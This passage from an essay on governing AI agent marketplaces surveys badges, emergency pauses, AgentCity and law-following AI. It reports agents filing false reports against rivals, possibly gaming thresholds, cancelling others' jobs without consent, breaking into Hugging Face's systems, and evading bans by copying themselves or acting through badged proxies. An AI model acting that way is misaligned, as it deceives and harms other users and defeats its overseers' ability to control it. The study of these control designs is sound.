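Penalties can be faster than a lawsuit. In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, software compared the firms' public production figures with fixed thresholds. It issued warnings, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm. Over 90 runs it issued 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The agents evidently responded to the fines. It is less clear whether they stopped colluding in every sense, because the researchers measured collusion by market concentration and specialisation, which the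 software also penalised. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

That market had only two firms, and software could see everything they produced. Larger fleets may have to rely on members to report one another, and dishonest members can exploit this. Ye and Steinhardt simulated social-media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery, with equal numbers of good and bad agents. At first, any report immediately removed the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones, because the retrained agents filed false reports against rivals, though nobody had trained them to. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because a rival who overfishes harms everyone.

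The remedy was to keep a reliability score for each agent over time and increase the penalty with each repeated offence, including false reports. The best version removed good agents half as often as the simple rule, while catching the same share of bad ones. No version was best in every setting. Removal was permanent in these simulations, but on an open network an expelled operator could register a new agent the next day. A reputation system therefore needs identities that are hard to replace, or deposits that are expensive to lose.

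### The Covenant: badges at the gateway

*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) proposes using a badge to provide that identity. The proposal's formal name is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Control and Service Exchange Protocol (AIGCSEP). Like Sato's protocol, it is one person's Internet-Draft. Howlett has published one version, which the IETF lists under no standards stream and which expires on December 10, 2026.

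A badge is a signed credential that names the agent, its owner and the organisation that issued it. In the draft's example, it lasts about six hours. Every gateway and payment service that follows the protocol must look up the badge in a public registry before accepting a connection. If the issuer revokes the badge, gateways drop the agent's connections and refuse new ones, and the agent's payment tokens freeze.

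In what Howlett calls the silo model, an excluded agent keeps running and retains whatever it already has. Nobody pursues it, but it can no longer buy computing power, data or other services from members. Similarly, when a bank loses its charter, the clearing network stops dealing with it.

The scheme can therefore work without universal membership, as long as most of the services that agents depend on check badges. However, a badge shows who is responsible for an agent but little about whom it is currently working for. An excluded agent could pay a member's agent to buy on its behalf. The member's agent would pass the gateway's check because its badge is valid, and someone would have to notice the arrangement and revoke that badge too.

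The Covenant also has an emergency stop with three levels:

- **Suspend** halts the agent and saves its state. The same authority or a higher one can let it resume.
- **Terminate** ends the session and rolls back unsettled transactions or marks them as interrupted. The operator may start the agent again.
- **Halt** stops everything immediately, without an orderly shutdown, and blocks new agents within its scope until someone with authority signs a resume order.

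Whoever orders a pause chooses which agents it covers, but only within the branch of the hierarchy they govern. A company can pause its own agents but not another company's, a parent can pause their child's assistant, and a regulator can pause every agent registered in its jurisdiction.

This limit prevents much abuse, but it also leaves the Covenant with many local stops and no global pause. If the buyer and seller in the server purchase had registered their agents in different countries, no single order could stop both agents unless the two governments had placed themselves under a common authority. Howlett leaves open who should hold power at the top of a hierarchy.

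### Punishing an action or making it impossible

A gateway that refuses a request blocks only the route it controls. If it controls every route to an action, its refusal makes the action impossible, which is called regimentation. Ghoroghi traces the idea to the "electronic institutions" of the early 2000s, in which software admitted agents to a market and held them to machine-readable roles and rules. In an auction of this kind, a late bid does not count as a bid, so there is no violation to punish.

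Regimentation has two advantages over sanctions: it stops the harm before it happens, and it works even when penalties would not deter the agent or its owner. Fines may not deter an agent whose owner has gone bankrupt, but the agent still can't spend money that a payment processor refuses to release.

However, many harms don't come from a single action that could be blocked. In the two-firm market, each production figure was ordinary, and only the pattern over several rounds revealed the collusion. As with the building's carbon allowance, rules about such patterns usually have to be enforced by sanctions afterwards.

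Some rules should arguably stay breakable, with a fine for breaking them. An agent can then break a wrong rule in an emergency and explain later, which it can't do if the rule is regimented (made impossible to break). This matters most for safety work, where an agent repairing a network outage might have to exceed a budget that was set without outages in mind.

### AgentCity: agents legislate, software executes, humans judge

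AgentCity, published in April 2026, combines several of these means. It grew out of a problem that *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) calls the logic monopoly, in which a society of agents plans its work, carries it out and judges the results, and no human can oversee the whole. AgentCity responds with a separation of powers in which agents write the working rules, software carries them out, and humans decide disputes. The rules are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain.

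The contracts have three tiers:

1. **Foundational contracts** define who may take part and what the economy is for. Humans write them, and agents cannot change them.
2. **Meta-contracts** set the procedures for legislating, executing and judging. In the current design humans write these too, and agents cannot change them.
3. **Operational contracts** govern particular jobs, including how agents divide the work, the budget, the deadline and the required quality. Agents write these.

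The agents' self-government is limited. They can decide how to do a job, but humans set the voting rules, the fees, the range of rewards, and how quickly an agent's reputation changes. The last of these matters because agents that controlled it could erase their own bad records.

An agent that proposes an operational contract needs at least five sponsors. The agents hear evidence, take a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds. At least 60% of them must then vote, each ranking all the options. The winner is the option that beats the most others head to head. Software checks the result against the foundational contract and rejects it if, for instance, it exceeds the budget. This check applies regimentation to lawmaking, because it prevents an unconstitutional rule from ever taking effect.

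Agents bid for the resulting jobs. Before anyone evaluates its work, an agent must commit to a record of what it did, so that it cannot change the record later. A monitoring module compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern, using two independent scores. If the difference is too large, the software freezes the agent and refers the case to a human panel. The panel can lift the freeze, penalise the owner, or freeze all of that owner's agents. This check could freeze an honest agent that has an unusual task, and it might miss an agent that has behaved badly from the start, because bad behaviour is that agent's usual pattern.

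Every agent also has to trace back to a responsible human. Tools and sub-agents inherit the owner of whatever created them, and the blockchain records the chain. Owners put down a deposit when they register, and penalties come out of it. AgentCity's condition for deterring a single cheat is, in simplified form:

chance of detection × deposit × share forfeited > profit from cheating

Suppose a seller's agent could take $20,000 for servers that do not exist, with a 50% chance of being caught and losing the whole deposit. To deter this fraud, the deposit would have to exceed $40,000, twice the value of the order, and a deposit that large would keep many honest small businesses out.

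The design has other gaps, most of which its designers acknowledge. An owner who is willing to lose the deposit can let their agent continue until someone catches it. Small groups of agents can coordinate their votes undetected. The design simply trusts the four clerk agents that run registration, debate, rule-checking and contract writing. It has no further defence if the human panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

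### An experiment without results

AgentCity's designers pre-registered an experiment, stating in advance their predictions and the results that would refute them. So far they have published only the design. A pilot with five agents showed that the setup was workable, but not that the system can govern agents.

In the main experiment, 200 agents share a pool of resources and have 200 rounds to complete ten projects of 25 tasks each. About 60% have cooperative personas, 25% self-interested ones and 15% adversarial ones. The designers run four versions ten times each: no rules, rules in prompts only, enforceable contracts without economic incentives, and the full system. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents join, including a voting bloc of five. At the same time, 20 of the most reputable agents leave and a finished project fails its audit.

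The main measures are how long cooperation lasts and how often agents deceive. The designers predict that the full system will complete at least eight of the ten projects, and that agents without rules will complete fewer than four. A second experiment tests whether the overhead of governing grows more slowly than the number of agents. It varies the population from 50 to 1,000 agents and compares only the two extremes, no rules and the full system.

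Even excellent results wouldn't settle the central claim, because the experiment simulates both the human judges, who follow fixed decision rules, and the agents' different owners. It can't show whether a real owner who loses a deposit would then fix the agent. With ten runs per version, it can also detect only very large differences.

### Do loyal agents add up to a good group?

AgentCity rests on the premise that if each agent answers to its own human, the whole group will serve human intentions. *Worse Together* comes close to testing this, since each of its agents worked for one user and none had instructions to do harm.

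In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent that served everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. When each researcher had a separate Opus 5 agent, the agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not. In a shared queue for software fixes, separate agents achieved 81%, compared with 92% for the single agent.

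Much of the failure was inaction. As groups grew from four to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, which makes a rule against it harder to justify.

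*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a small but clear example of how inspecting agents one by one could miss differences in a group's results. Groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. Results differed markedly depending on whether the agents in a group received the same random number or different ones, even though the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases.

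These experiments count against the premise in its simple form. They do not refute AgentCity, because their agents had no deposits, votes or human judges. But accountability to owners looks like the wrong remedy for this kind of failure. When sixteen agents wait for one another and a valuable job goes undone, it is hard to say which owner to hold accountable. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own helped. When it was told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent, though the largest teams still did not. AgentCity's legislature might help in a similar way by setting priorities and budgets. If so, the benefit would come from making decisions together rather than from each agent's loyalty to its owner.

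### Why join, and what happens outside?

An operator's main reason to join is access to other members. A seller needs a badge to get orders from badged agents, and a buyer's agent needs one to reach those sellers. Membership also makes strangers easier to deal with, because someone identifiable answers for each agent. In return, the operator has to pay for audits or a deposit, accept limits on its agents, and risk having them stopped. An operator who stays outside avoids these burdens and may still benefit when members restrain themselves, so joining is worthwhile only if exclusion would be worse than the burdens of membership.

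Requiring badges is hard at the beginning, because the first shop to do so turns away every customer without one while its competitors continue to serve them. Howlett expects adoption to reinforce itself. That is plausible once most services check badges, but it gives the first few little reason to start. A company with a large market has less of this problem. Amazon could impose its agent terms because sellers had more to lose than it did. Common charters may therefore begin as the terms of big marketplaces and payment networks. Other companies would have reason to worry about who writes them, since a marketplace that can exclude any agent at its discretion can exclude a competitor's.

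Agents outside a charter would not necessarily be malicious, since some would belong to hobbyists or to small firms that could not afford the deposit. They could still trade with one another under looser rules or none, and the charter's pause would not bind them. The Covenant lets an excluded agent return with a new badge once its owner has fixed the problem, which at least gives the owner a reason to cooperate.

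Exclusion works on agents that need something from the members and ask for it. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 broke in without asking for access. A badge check would have helped only if it had protected every system they could reach and they had been unable to break through it.

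## How far does the comparison with national law hold?

Charters borrow much of their vocabulary from the state, including constitutions, amendments and appeals. The reasoning behind the comparison is roughly this:

1. States govern strangers with conflicting aims through public rules that apply to everyone.
2. Agents on a shared network are strangers with conflicting aims.
3. Therefore, agents on a shared network need something like law.

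This argument is harder to defend when agents can be copied. In a simple case, a seller's agent in the marketplace for computer equipment takes deposits for servers that its operator does not have, and the marketplace bans it. Ten minutes later the operator starts a copy under a new name, with the same model, instructions and saved files. National law has long dealt with fraud and repeat offenders, but it has no experience with offenders who can be copied.

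### Are the premises true?

The first premise is true, but it leaves out what makes a state's rules work, which includes courts, police and a population that mostly obeys out of habit or conviction. But rules can also work without a state behind them, so "something like law" need not mean "something like a government". The political economist Elinor Ostrom described communities in many parts of the world that shared a resource their members could have ruined by taking too much. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018), a dissertation that summarises her work, emphasises that these communities avoided ruin through their own institutions, without outside coercion.

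The second premise is about half true. Agents with different owners are strangers in that they cannot trust each other's instructions. But two agents may run on the same model, which would make them more alike than any two citizens. The conflicting aims mostly belong to the agents' operators, who are already subject to national law.

The argument also depends on the unstated premise that rules change what agents do. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) supports this premise with a simulated market in which only the rules of exchange changed, while the agents and payoffs stayed the same. Changing the rules shifted the results by about as much as large differences between model families. This is encouraging because a marketplace can choose its rules but not its members' models.

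### Rules about making rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a society with only rules of conduct, such as bans on theft and violence, would have no way to settle which rules were in force, change them deliberately, or decide with authority whether someone had broken one. A legal system fixes these defects with secondary rules, which are rules about the other rules. A rule of recognition identifies the valid rules, rules of change govern how people make and repeal them, and rules of adjudication determine who settles disputes.

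All of this applies to a marketplace too, and recognition probably works better there. A gateway can confirm that it has the current charter by checking a digital signature, whereas lawyers can argue for years about what the law is. The banned seller shows why the rest is necessary. If the charter provides only that the marketplace may ban an agent, it leaves unclear whether the ban covers a copy. Someone needs the authority to decide, and the members then need a way to add the answer to the charter.

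Hart also thought that a legal system depends on an "internal point of view", in which people treat a rule as a proper standard for conduct instead of just predicting the penalty for breaking it. It is hard to know whether an AI agent can have this attitude. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes rules for agents built on language models as working less through punishment than through guidance and self-correction, which at least resembles Hart's idea. But Hart required the attitude only of officials, and ordinary citizens could obey for any reason, including fear. A charter can therefore work without agents that have this attitude if the people who run its gateways and hear its appeals have it, and are willing to enforce the rules even when that means banning their biggest customer.

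Buchanan and Tullock's work on choosing rules helps with a different question, how many members must agree before the group can act. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), each member weighs two expected costs:

total cost = cost of decisions that others impose + cost of reaching agreement

As the number of people who must agree rises, the harm that a decision can impose on those who oppose it falls, reaching zero at unanimity because anyone can block it. But agreement takes more effort, since each extra person must be persuaded and may hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes the total of that harm and effort, so it should be higher for decisions that could ruin a member than for routine ones. Agents might make high thresholds more practical because they can bargain in seconds, at least when no human has to sign.

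The argument that people can agree on a procedure before they know which side they will be on is weaker here, because the company that runs the marketplace knows it will always be the one issuing the bans. Members can also test a proposed rule on thousands of past orders to see who would have gained. The better they can predict who will gain from a rule, the more their votes on procedure will depend on the outcomes they expect.

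### Divided powers and appeal

Suppose the company that runs the marketplace also sells servers there. If it writes the rules, judges the banned seller and keeps the seller's deposit, it has a motive to ban competitors. A 2011 experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker shows the damage unchecked power can do. As *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes it, some groups of people jointly owned $120, and each member chose how much to take for private use. In certain groups one player, the "king", could take everything the others had left. That right alone destroyed the cooperation that people sustained when everyone had equal power. The 2026 paper adapts the game for AI agents.

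The usual remedy is to divide the powers, as *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) does between agents, software and humans. It also restricts the human judges. A panel must have at least five members, none connected with a participating agent, and a two-thirds vote can take away a judge's deposit.

Appeals matter a great deal when bans are based on reports, because agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations filed false ones. If the banned seller does have the servers, its operator needs someone to check the warehouse records. The longer this takes, the more reason even an honest operator has to evade the charter by starting a copy of the seller to stay in business.

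### Why a ban is weaker than a prison sentence

A network lacks much of what makes national law effective. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force within a territory, and a marketplace has neither. It can refuse the seller's offers, but the agent keeps running on the seller's computers, and the buyers may have to go to a national court to recover their deposits. In this respect a charter is more like the rulebook of a stock exchange, which can fine or expel members but depends on the state for any further enforcement.

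Leaving a marketplace is also much easier than leaving a country. Few people can change countries because they dislike a law, but an operator may be able to move its agents to a rival marketplace in an afternoon. This makes membership more voluntary than citizenship and limits how badly a marketplace can treat its members, as long as it has rivals. However, it also lets operators that cheat leave before anyone fines them.

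Strict rules do not necessarily drive everyone away. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) cites a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people increasingly moved to groups with penalties, even when they had at first preferred groups without them. But the paper itself found that reasoning models become free-riders in similar games, so agents might not do the same.

The banned seller doesn't even have to leave. What its copy can do depends on what the marketplace banned:

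- If it banned a credential, the copy gets a new one and carries on.
- If it banned the software, by refusing anything with the same files, the operator can change a few words in the instructions. Banning the underlying model would be harder to evade, but it would also exclude every honest operator who uses that model.
- If it banned the operator, the ban covers the copy too, provided the marketplace can find out who runs it.

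Banning the operator is clearly the best of these, which is why several designs trace every agent to a person or organisation. But the operator can still set up a new company to run the copy. People have long escaped debts by closing one company and opening another in the same business, and some countries respond by disqualifying the directors personally. Companies, like agents, are artificial, quick to create and impossible to imprison, so company law may be a better model for a charter than criminal law.

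Copying also distorts elections. Like NIP-AA, AgentCity counts agents rather than owners, so an operator who can afford more deposits can buy more votes. The system looks for agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways, and it can delay a proposal when such a group holds the decisive votes. But honest operators' agents might also produce similar rankings if they use the same model. Giving each verified operator one vote would avoid most of these problems, though a hobbyist's vote would then count as much as Amazon's.

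### Punishment, prevention and speed

Criminal law works partly because people dislike punishment. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) points out that an agent built only to do what its principal (the person it acts for) intends would by default lack a person's innate morality and fear of prison or a ruined reputation.

A penalty can work on an agent whether or not the agent minds it, as long as it counts against something the agent is pursuing. In the two-firm market described earlier, fines changed the agents' behaviour, presumably because the agents were trying to make a profit. But a copy of a banned agent starts with a clean record and may not know about the ban, so penalties have to deter the operator.

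It is hard to say whether the copy deserves the ban, since it has all the original's dispositions but has not taken anyone's deposit. A charter can mostly leave this question open, because the ban exists to protect buyers from the operator, who is responsible for both agents.

National law mostly lets people act and holds them responsible later, while a gateway can refuse a forbidden order every time. According to Lawfare, people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automated monitoring could also enforce rules more aggressively than legislators intended. A clumsy law is tolerable partly because police officers ignore it when it makes no sense. Someone who breaks a bad law can also challenge it in court, which is one way that law improves. If a gateway makes violations impossible, nobody can bring such a test case, so operators need another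 way to contest a rule.

No court could stop the copy within ten minutes, but states can act first and hold the hearing later, through arrests, orders that freeze bank accounts and, in a crisis, emergency powers. A charter can likewise suspend a suspect's credential automatically and have a human review the decision. However, a mistake in a gateway's code could suspend thousands of honest sellers before anyone reads the first complaint, whereas police officers who misread a law arrest people one at a time.

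### Who should write the charter and change it?

Part of a national constitution's claim to authority is that the people or their representatives adopted it. Few of the charters described so far were adopted in any similar way, and a large marketplace would probably just present its terms. Operators do consent by joining, and this consent is meaningful if they understand the terms and have somewhere else to go, but much less so if one marketplace has most of the customers.

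In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider calls the everyday version of this problem "implicit feudalism", in which online communities tolerate highly centralised rule with little accountability. He suggests, with some reluctance, that each community could have an AI agent that governs it under a constitution written by the members in ordinary language, so that people who cannot program could write and amend their own rules. The members could set the vote needed to amend the text, and a supermajority could override the agent. The hosting platform might add a "meta-constitution" to limit what any community can adopt. However, the agent might interpret the same text differently on different occasions, which is worrying because it would have an administrator's powers.

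In a marketplace, operators have the strongest claim to vote on amendments, because they have accepted the terms and pay when their agents break them. Agents have a weaker claim. They may know better than their operators which rules cause trouble, so it makes sense to let them propose changes. But an operator can choose an agent's model, write its instructions and start more copies of it, so a separate vote for agents is mostly an extra vote for operators. Agents would have a stronger claim if there were good reason to think they had interests of their own.

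Outsiders are the hardest group to include. Buchanan and Tullock's unanimity rule protects only members. If every seller in the marketplace agreed to a minimum price, nothing would be imposed on any seller, but the sellers would still have formed a cartel, and buyers would pay the higher prices. Outsiders therefore need protections that the members cannot vote away. A charter could give them a veto over rules that affect them. National law can also provide many of these protections. For example, competition law can forbid the minimum price whatever the charter allows.

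### Do agents keep rules they made themselves?

Legitimacy may also have practical value. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, people shared a resource that lost value for everyone if they took too much. Ruan and Zhang report that groups achieved 37% of the best possible result when they could not communicate, and 97–100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose penalties they had chosen themselves. Ruan and Zhang also credit Ostrom with showing that people comply better with rules they made than with identical rules imposed on them.

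If that claim is right, it's a strong argument for letting members write their own charter. But the jump from 37% to nearly 100% does not establish the claim, because those groups gained communication, penalties and choice all at once. Ruan and Zhang also cite a 2016 study by Abatayo and Lynham in support, but it appears to have found no advantage for self-made rules when the rules were the same.

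The question seems open for AI agents. Ruan and Zhang describe a 2025 replication by Dante in which agents achieved 100% efficiency with both agreements and penalties but failed when they could only communicate. This suggests that the penalties were essential, but it does not isolate the effect of authorship. Despite its name, the "endogenous compliance premium" in AgentCity's planned experiment measures the effect of enforcement, because it compares rules that contracts enforce with rules that appear only in prompts.

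*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives agents who share a simulated fishery the power to make laws. They choose their catches, discuss possible laws, write them as short programs and vote. Software checks each proposal first, and the laws that pass stay in force in later rounds. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but this advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity. The agents readily drafted laws to remove members but almost never passed them. A marketplace that needed a vote to expel each cheat might face the same reluctance.

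A cleaner test would give two groups the same rules with the same enforcement and let only one group write them. Even a positive result might not apply to the banned seller's copy. People may follow their own rules because they remember agreeing to them, and a copy started from files saved before the vote would have no such memory. But if self-made rules work better because they suit local conditions, the copy would benefit as much as any other agent.

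### Could agents simply follow existing law?

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the laws that humans already have. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal, but it would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones.

Their case rests largely on legitimacy. AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group, so their values are a poor basis for restraining everyone's agents. In a democracy, elected legislatures make the laws and independent courts interpret them. Unlike ethics, law also has recognised sources and an established way to settle disputes about its meaning. The same objection applies equally to a charter written by one researcher or one marketplace.

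O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent agents from breaking the law rather than rely on penalties afterward, because lawbreaking may be hard to detect and the company behind the agent may be unable to pay. They would test agents before deployment in high-stakes uses, and they suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacks an ID certifying it as law-following. This ID check is similar to a charter's gateway, so the two approaches are less opposed than they first appear. But O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about agents that work for governments and are unsure what to require of private ones, which would make up most of a marketplace.

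Suppose the banned seller's operator tells a law-following copy to register under a false identity. The copy should refuse, because this is probably fraud. If the operator instead uses its real name and ignores the ban, it may be breaking only the marketplace's terms. Whether the copy should then refuse depends on which laws it has to follow, which O'Keefe and colleagues leave open.

Conflicts between countries' laws make the choice harder. The buyer, the seller and the payment firm may be in three countries, and one country may require what another forbids. Testing is harder too, since a good score on one country's law may mean little elsewhere. In the discussion of an earlier essay, *Law Following AI 1*, O'Keefe told a critic that agents would have to follow a defined set of laws, not all of them. A short list of serious prohibitions, such as those on fraud and theft, would probably produce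 fewer conflicts, but somebody would have to choose the list, which is much like writing a charter.

Many statutes are also vague. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule, which would keep it from acting on an eccentric legal theory. The prediction must leave out improper influences, or an agent that could hide the evidence of an act might conclude that the act is legal. The method works badly for questions that are unlikely to reach a court. It could also make one judge enormously powerful, since a single ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following agent. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

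Fraud also raises the problem of intent. Most participants at the workshop favoured attributing to an AI system whatever mental state best explains its behaviour, although many doubted that AI systems have mental states at all.

Critics also dispute the plan to give agents legal duties without full legal personhood, for which Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a possible precedent in Spanish law in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. Some worry that blaming agents would draw attention away from developers. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would have their own duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. Other critics think duties would be unworkable without rights such as counsel and appeal, and Lawfare accepts that some rights will be necessary.

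### What agency law adds

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant whose boss hands over a document at 3 p.m. and says only that it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. This choice was probably within the assistant's authority, because someone in that position could reasonably believe that the boss would agree to it. The same test suits the support contract that caused trouble under the six purchasing rules. However "spend" is defined, the question is whether the agent could reasonably believe that the company wanted a three-year commitment.

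Desai and Riedl think that such law applies to software "only by analogy". They use it to identify harms, then look for technical ways to avoid them. One is the application programming interface (API), through which a seller's system accepts only certain requests from outside programs. Another is training agents to be loyal and to handle conflicts of interest. They oppose legal personhood for agents because companies could use it to avoid liability. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, and a Canadian tribunal rejected it.

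On this view, the operator of the banned seller's copy is using the same tool again, and the law should hold the operator responsible. In practice, suing the operator can be difficult. According to an article from the Institute for Law & AI, developers may escape negligence claims by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what an agent did. The article urges US courts to relax the foreseeability requirement in personal injury cases. Insurance can also weaken the threat of a lawsuit. According to Lawfare, liability makes insured companies more careful only if insurers can price the risks accurately or help to reduce them, and insurers seem not to have improved safety much in cybersecurity.

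Law-following design and agency law both focus on an agent and the people responsible for it, which works well for fraud but much less well for the shopping agents' price spiral. Each agent obeyed the law and served its principal loyally, so there is nobody to sue and no illegal order to refuse. Such cases would need a new rule, and the market's own members are likely to notice the need well before a legislature does.

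## Who may call a global pause, and how many must agree?

When shopping agents set off a price spiral, the market's own members are well placed to stop it, provided they have the power. A government might also have powers to stop the agents, but the members would be unwise to wait for it to act. Suppose the marketplace for computer equipment adds a rule to its charter that the community may pause every agent. The rule has no effect until the charter also defines the community, names the trigger holders (the people or bodies entitled to call a pause) and sets a threshold (the number or share of them who must agree).

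### Who is the community?

Operators have the best claim to call a pause, just as they do to vote on amendments. Most lose money while their agents are paused, so they have a reason not to call one lightly. But a seller that has already sold its stock loses nothing when the market stops, while its competitors lose a day's trade. Operators may also wait too long to call a pause if their own agents are profiting from the problem.

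Agents themselves could be allowed to call a global pause. They might notice trouble within seconds, but an agent's vote is mostly an extra vote for its operator.

The community could instead consist of people. A charter from FablePool defines a citizen as a natural person with a single entry in a registry. Every active citizen has exactly one vote, and neither money nor seniority can add to it. This definition is clear, but it means that whoever controls admission to the registry decides who belongs to the community.

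Outsiders may suffer most from a runaway fleet, and most charters give them no say. Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, has one way to include them. Its users deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, to earn rewards, and receive a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on how Lido works. *Lido tiebreaker committee (one pager)* explains that they could therefore change the terms for depositors without the depositors' consent. Under Lido's *LIP-28*, depositors who object to a decision can lock up their stETH. If the locked amount passes a proposed 10% of all deposits, no decision covered by the scheme can take effect until the objectors have withdrawn their money.

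Lido's pause shows that people without a vote can be given the power to trigger one. It isn't a model for a global pause, because it stops Lido's rule-making but leaves the service running. The marketplace could give a similar power to its buyers' customers, who would otherwise learn of a problem only when their servers failed to arrive.

At least one charter, Ternary Logic's *Constitutional Governance Blueprint*, forbids anyone to pause, suspend or terminate the system, and omits the software functions that would make it possible. This rules out abuse of a pause, but also leaves no way to stop the system in an emergency.

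### Fake identities

Suppose the marketplace has 100 honest members, and any 20 members can call a pause. If registration is free, one person can register 20 fake members and stop the market at will. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

Setting the threshold as a share of the membership does not help much against fake members. With a 20% rule and 100 honest members, 25 fakes could call a pause, because they would make up a fifth of the 125 members. The rule also lets fakes block a pause by staying silent. Once 401 have joined, the 100 honest members are less than 20% of the total and cannot call a pause even if they all agree.

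Agents make such attacks easier. On Nostr, the open messaging network, an agent joins NIP-AA by generating its own cryptographic key, and a human guardian is optional. An agent at the highest level of autonomy can create other agents and act as their guardian. Each level requires published evidence, which slows an attacker, but one patient person might still build a large group of agents that vouch for one another.

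One vote for each verified operator is probably the best rule for a marketplace, where the members are companies with legal names and bank accounts. Deposits would also make fake members expensive, but they favour rich members. The one-vote rule is much harder to apply on a network like Nostr, whose users may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Even in a marketplace, someone has to decide whether a company's five subsidiaries are one operator or five.

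### Votes that money can buy

Many blockchain networks prevent fake identities from adding votes by counting tokens instead of members. Someone who splits 1,000 tokens among ten accounts still has 1,000 votes. However, this method gives much more voting power to people who can afford more tokens.

For example, MakerDAO (now called Sky) runs Dai, a digital currency designed to stay at one US dollar, and for years holders of its MKR token voted on its rules. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, an analysis based on figures from June 2022, found that ten wallets together held enough MKR to shut the whole system down. Some of those wallets may have had the same owner.

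Voters do not have to own the tokens they use. MakerDAO's *Episode 163* (2021) summarises a public call in which participants pointed out that an attacker could borrow MKR tokens from lending services. One participant suggested requiring tokens to sit in a wallet for some time before anyone could use them for a shutdown or a vote. This waiting period would stop an attacker from briefly borrowing tokens to vote, but would not stop them from buying tokens.

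A community that counts votes by token has to expect its richest members, whatever their motives, to help write the rules on acquiring more tokens, including the rules on borrowing. Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) proposed urgent changes to protect the system from possible "governance attacks", in which someone gathers enough votes to take control. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* reported that the changes greatly expanded borrowing against MKR, and described them as a strategic voting maneuver by Sky's founder, Rune Christensen. Their quick approval led to a dispute about transparency.

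### From one participant to a full vote

Once the marketplace has defined its community, it can let all members call a pause, or only a few of them. The broadest rule is in *The Constitution*, which Article 11 AI, a small American company, wrote for humans and AI systems that work together. Article 18 of that document lets any participant pull an emergency brake if serious harm is imminent. Everyone's actions then pause while the group reviews the matter, and nobody is punished for pulling the brake in good faith.

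The promise not to punish people is sensible, because the first person to notice a disaster will rarely be certain of it. But Article 11 AI's *Join the Collective* invites any human or AI to join, and in such an open group an attacker needs only one identity to abuse the pause.

Article 11 AI's other documents make it less clear who may use the brake. *Complete Reference for AI Systems*, from May 2026, lists the brake among the core articles but gives one human 51% of the authority and a veto. A diagram in *Governed, Constitutional, Chosen* shows the human authority holding the brake. Perhaps anyone may stop the group and the human decides what happens next, but a charter for strangers would have to be explicit about this.

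The *Agent Emergency Suspend Protocol* (2026), a clause drafted for agents on Nostr, lets guardians call a pause by signing an order with two of their three keys. The order suspends all agent actions until a review, and the suspended agents announce the suspension publicly. The two-of-three rule prevents someone who steals one key from triggering a pause, while still letting the guardians call one if a key is lost.

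The clause is only a summary and leaves open whether the three guardians are responsible for one agent or for the whole network. It also gives the suspension order the same message number that NIP-AA uses for votes on clauses, so software could confuse the two. If guardians are optional, as they are in NIP-AA, some agents will have nobody to suspend them.

A council is a compromise between a few guardians and the whole membership. The members could elect people with the time and expertise to judge an emergency, and vote them out if they judge badly. ZKsync, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council whose powers depend on how many of its members sign. ZK Nation's *Schedule 2* sets out the rules:

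- Three signers can freeze the network's contracts for 12 hours.
- Nine can freeze them for seven days.
- Nine can also lift a freeze early, or change the number needed for the 12-hour freeze to anything from one to nine.

After the council has used both freezes, it cannot start another until an emergency upgrade passes, so it cannot keep the network frozen indefinitely by repeating freezes. That upgrade needs approval from nine council members, five members of a separate group of guardians and three signers from the ZKsync Foundation.

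The best feature of these rules is that a longer freeze needs more signatures. A mistaken 12-hour freeze is a nuisance, so it makes sense to let three people trigger one that short, but a week's freeze could ruin a business that depends on the network.

A full vote has the most legitimacy but is much too slow to stop an attack. A vote at Lido takes five days, and if too few people take part, the organisers have to rerun it. In the 2021 call, Niklas Kunkel of MakerDAO said response times in comparable incidents were minutes to hours at best. The members as a whole are better suited to choosing the trigger holders and judging their decisions afterwards.

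### MakerDAO's module, where stopping the system costs money

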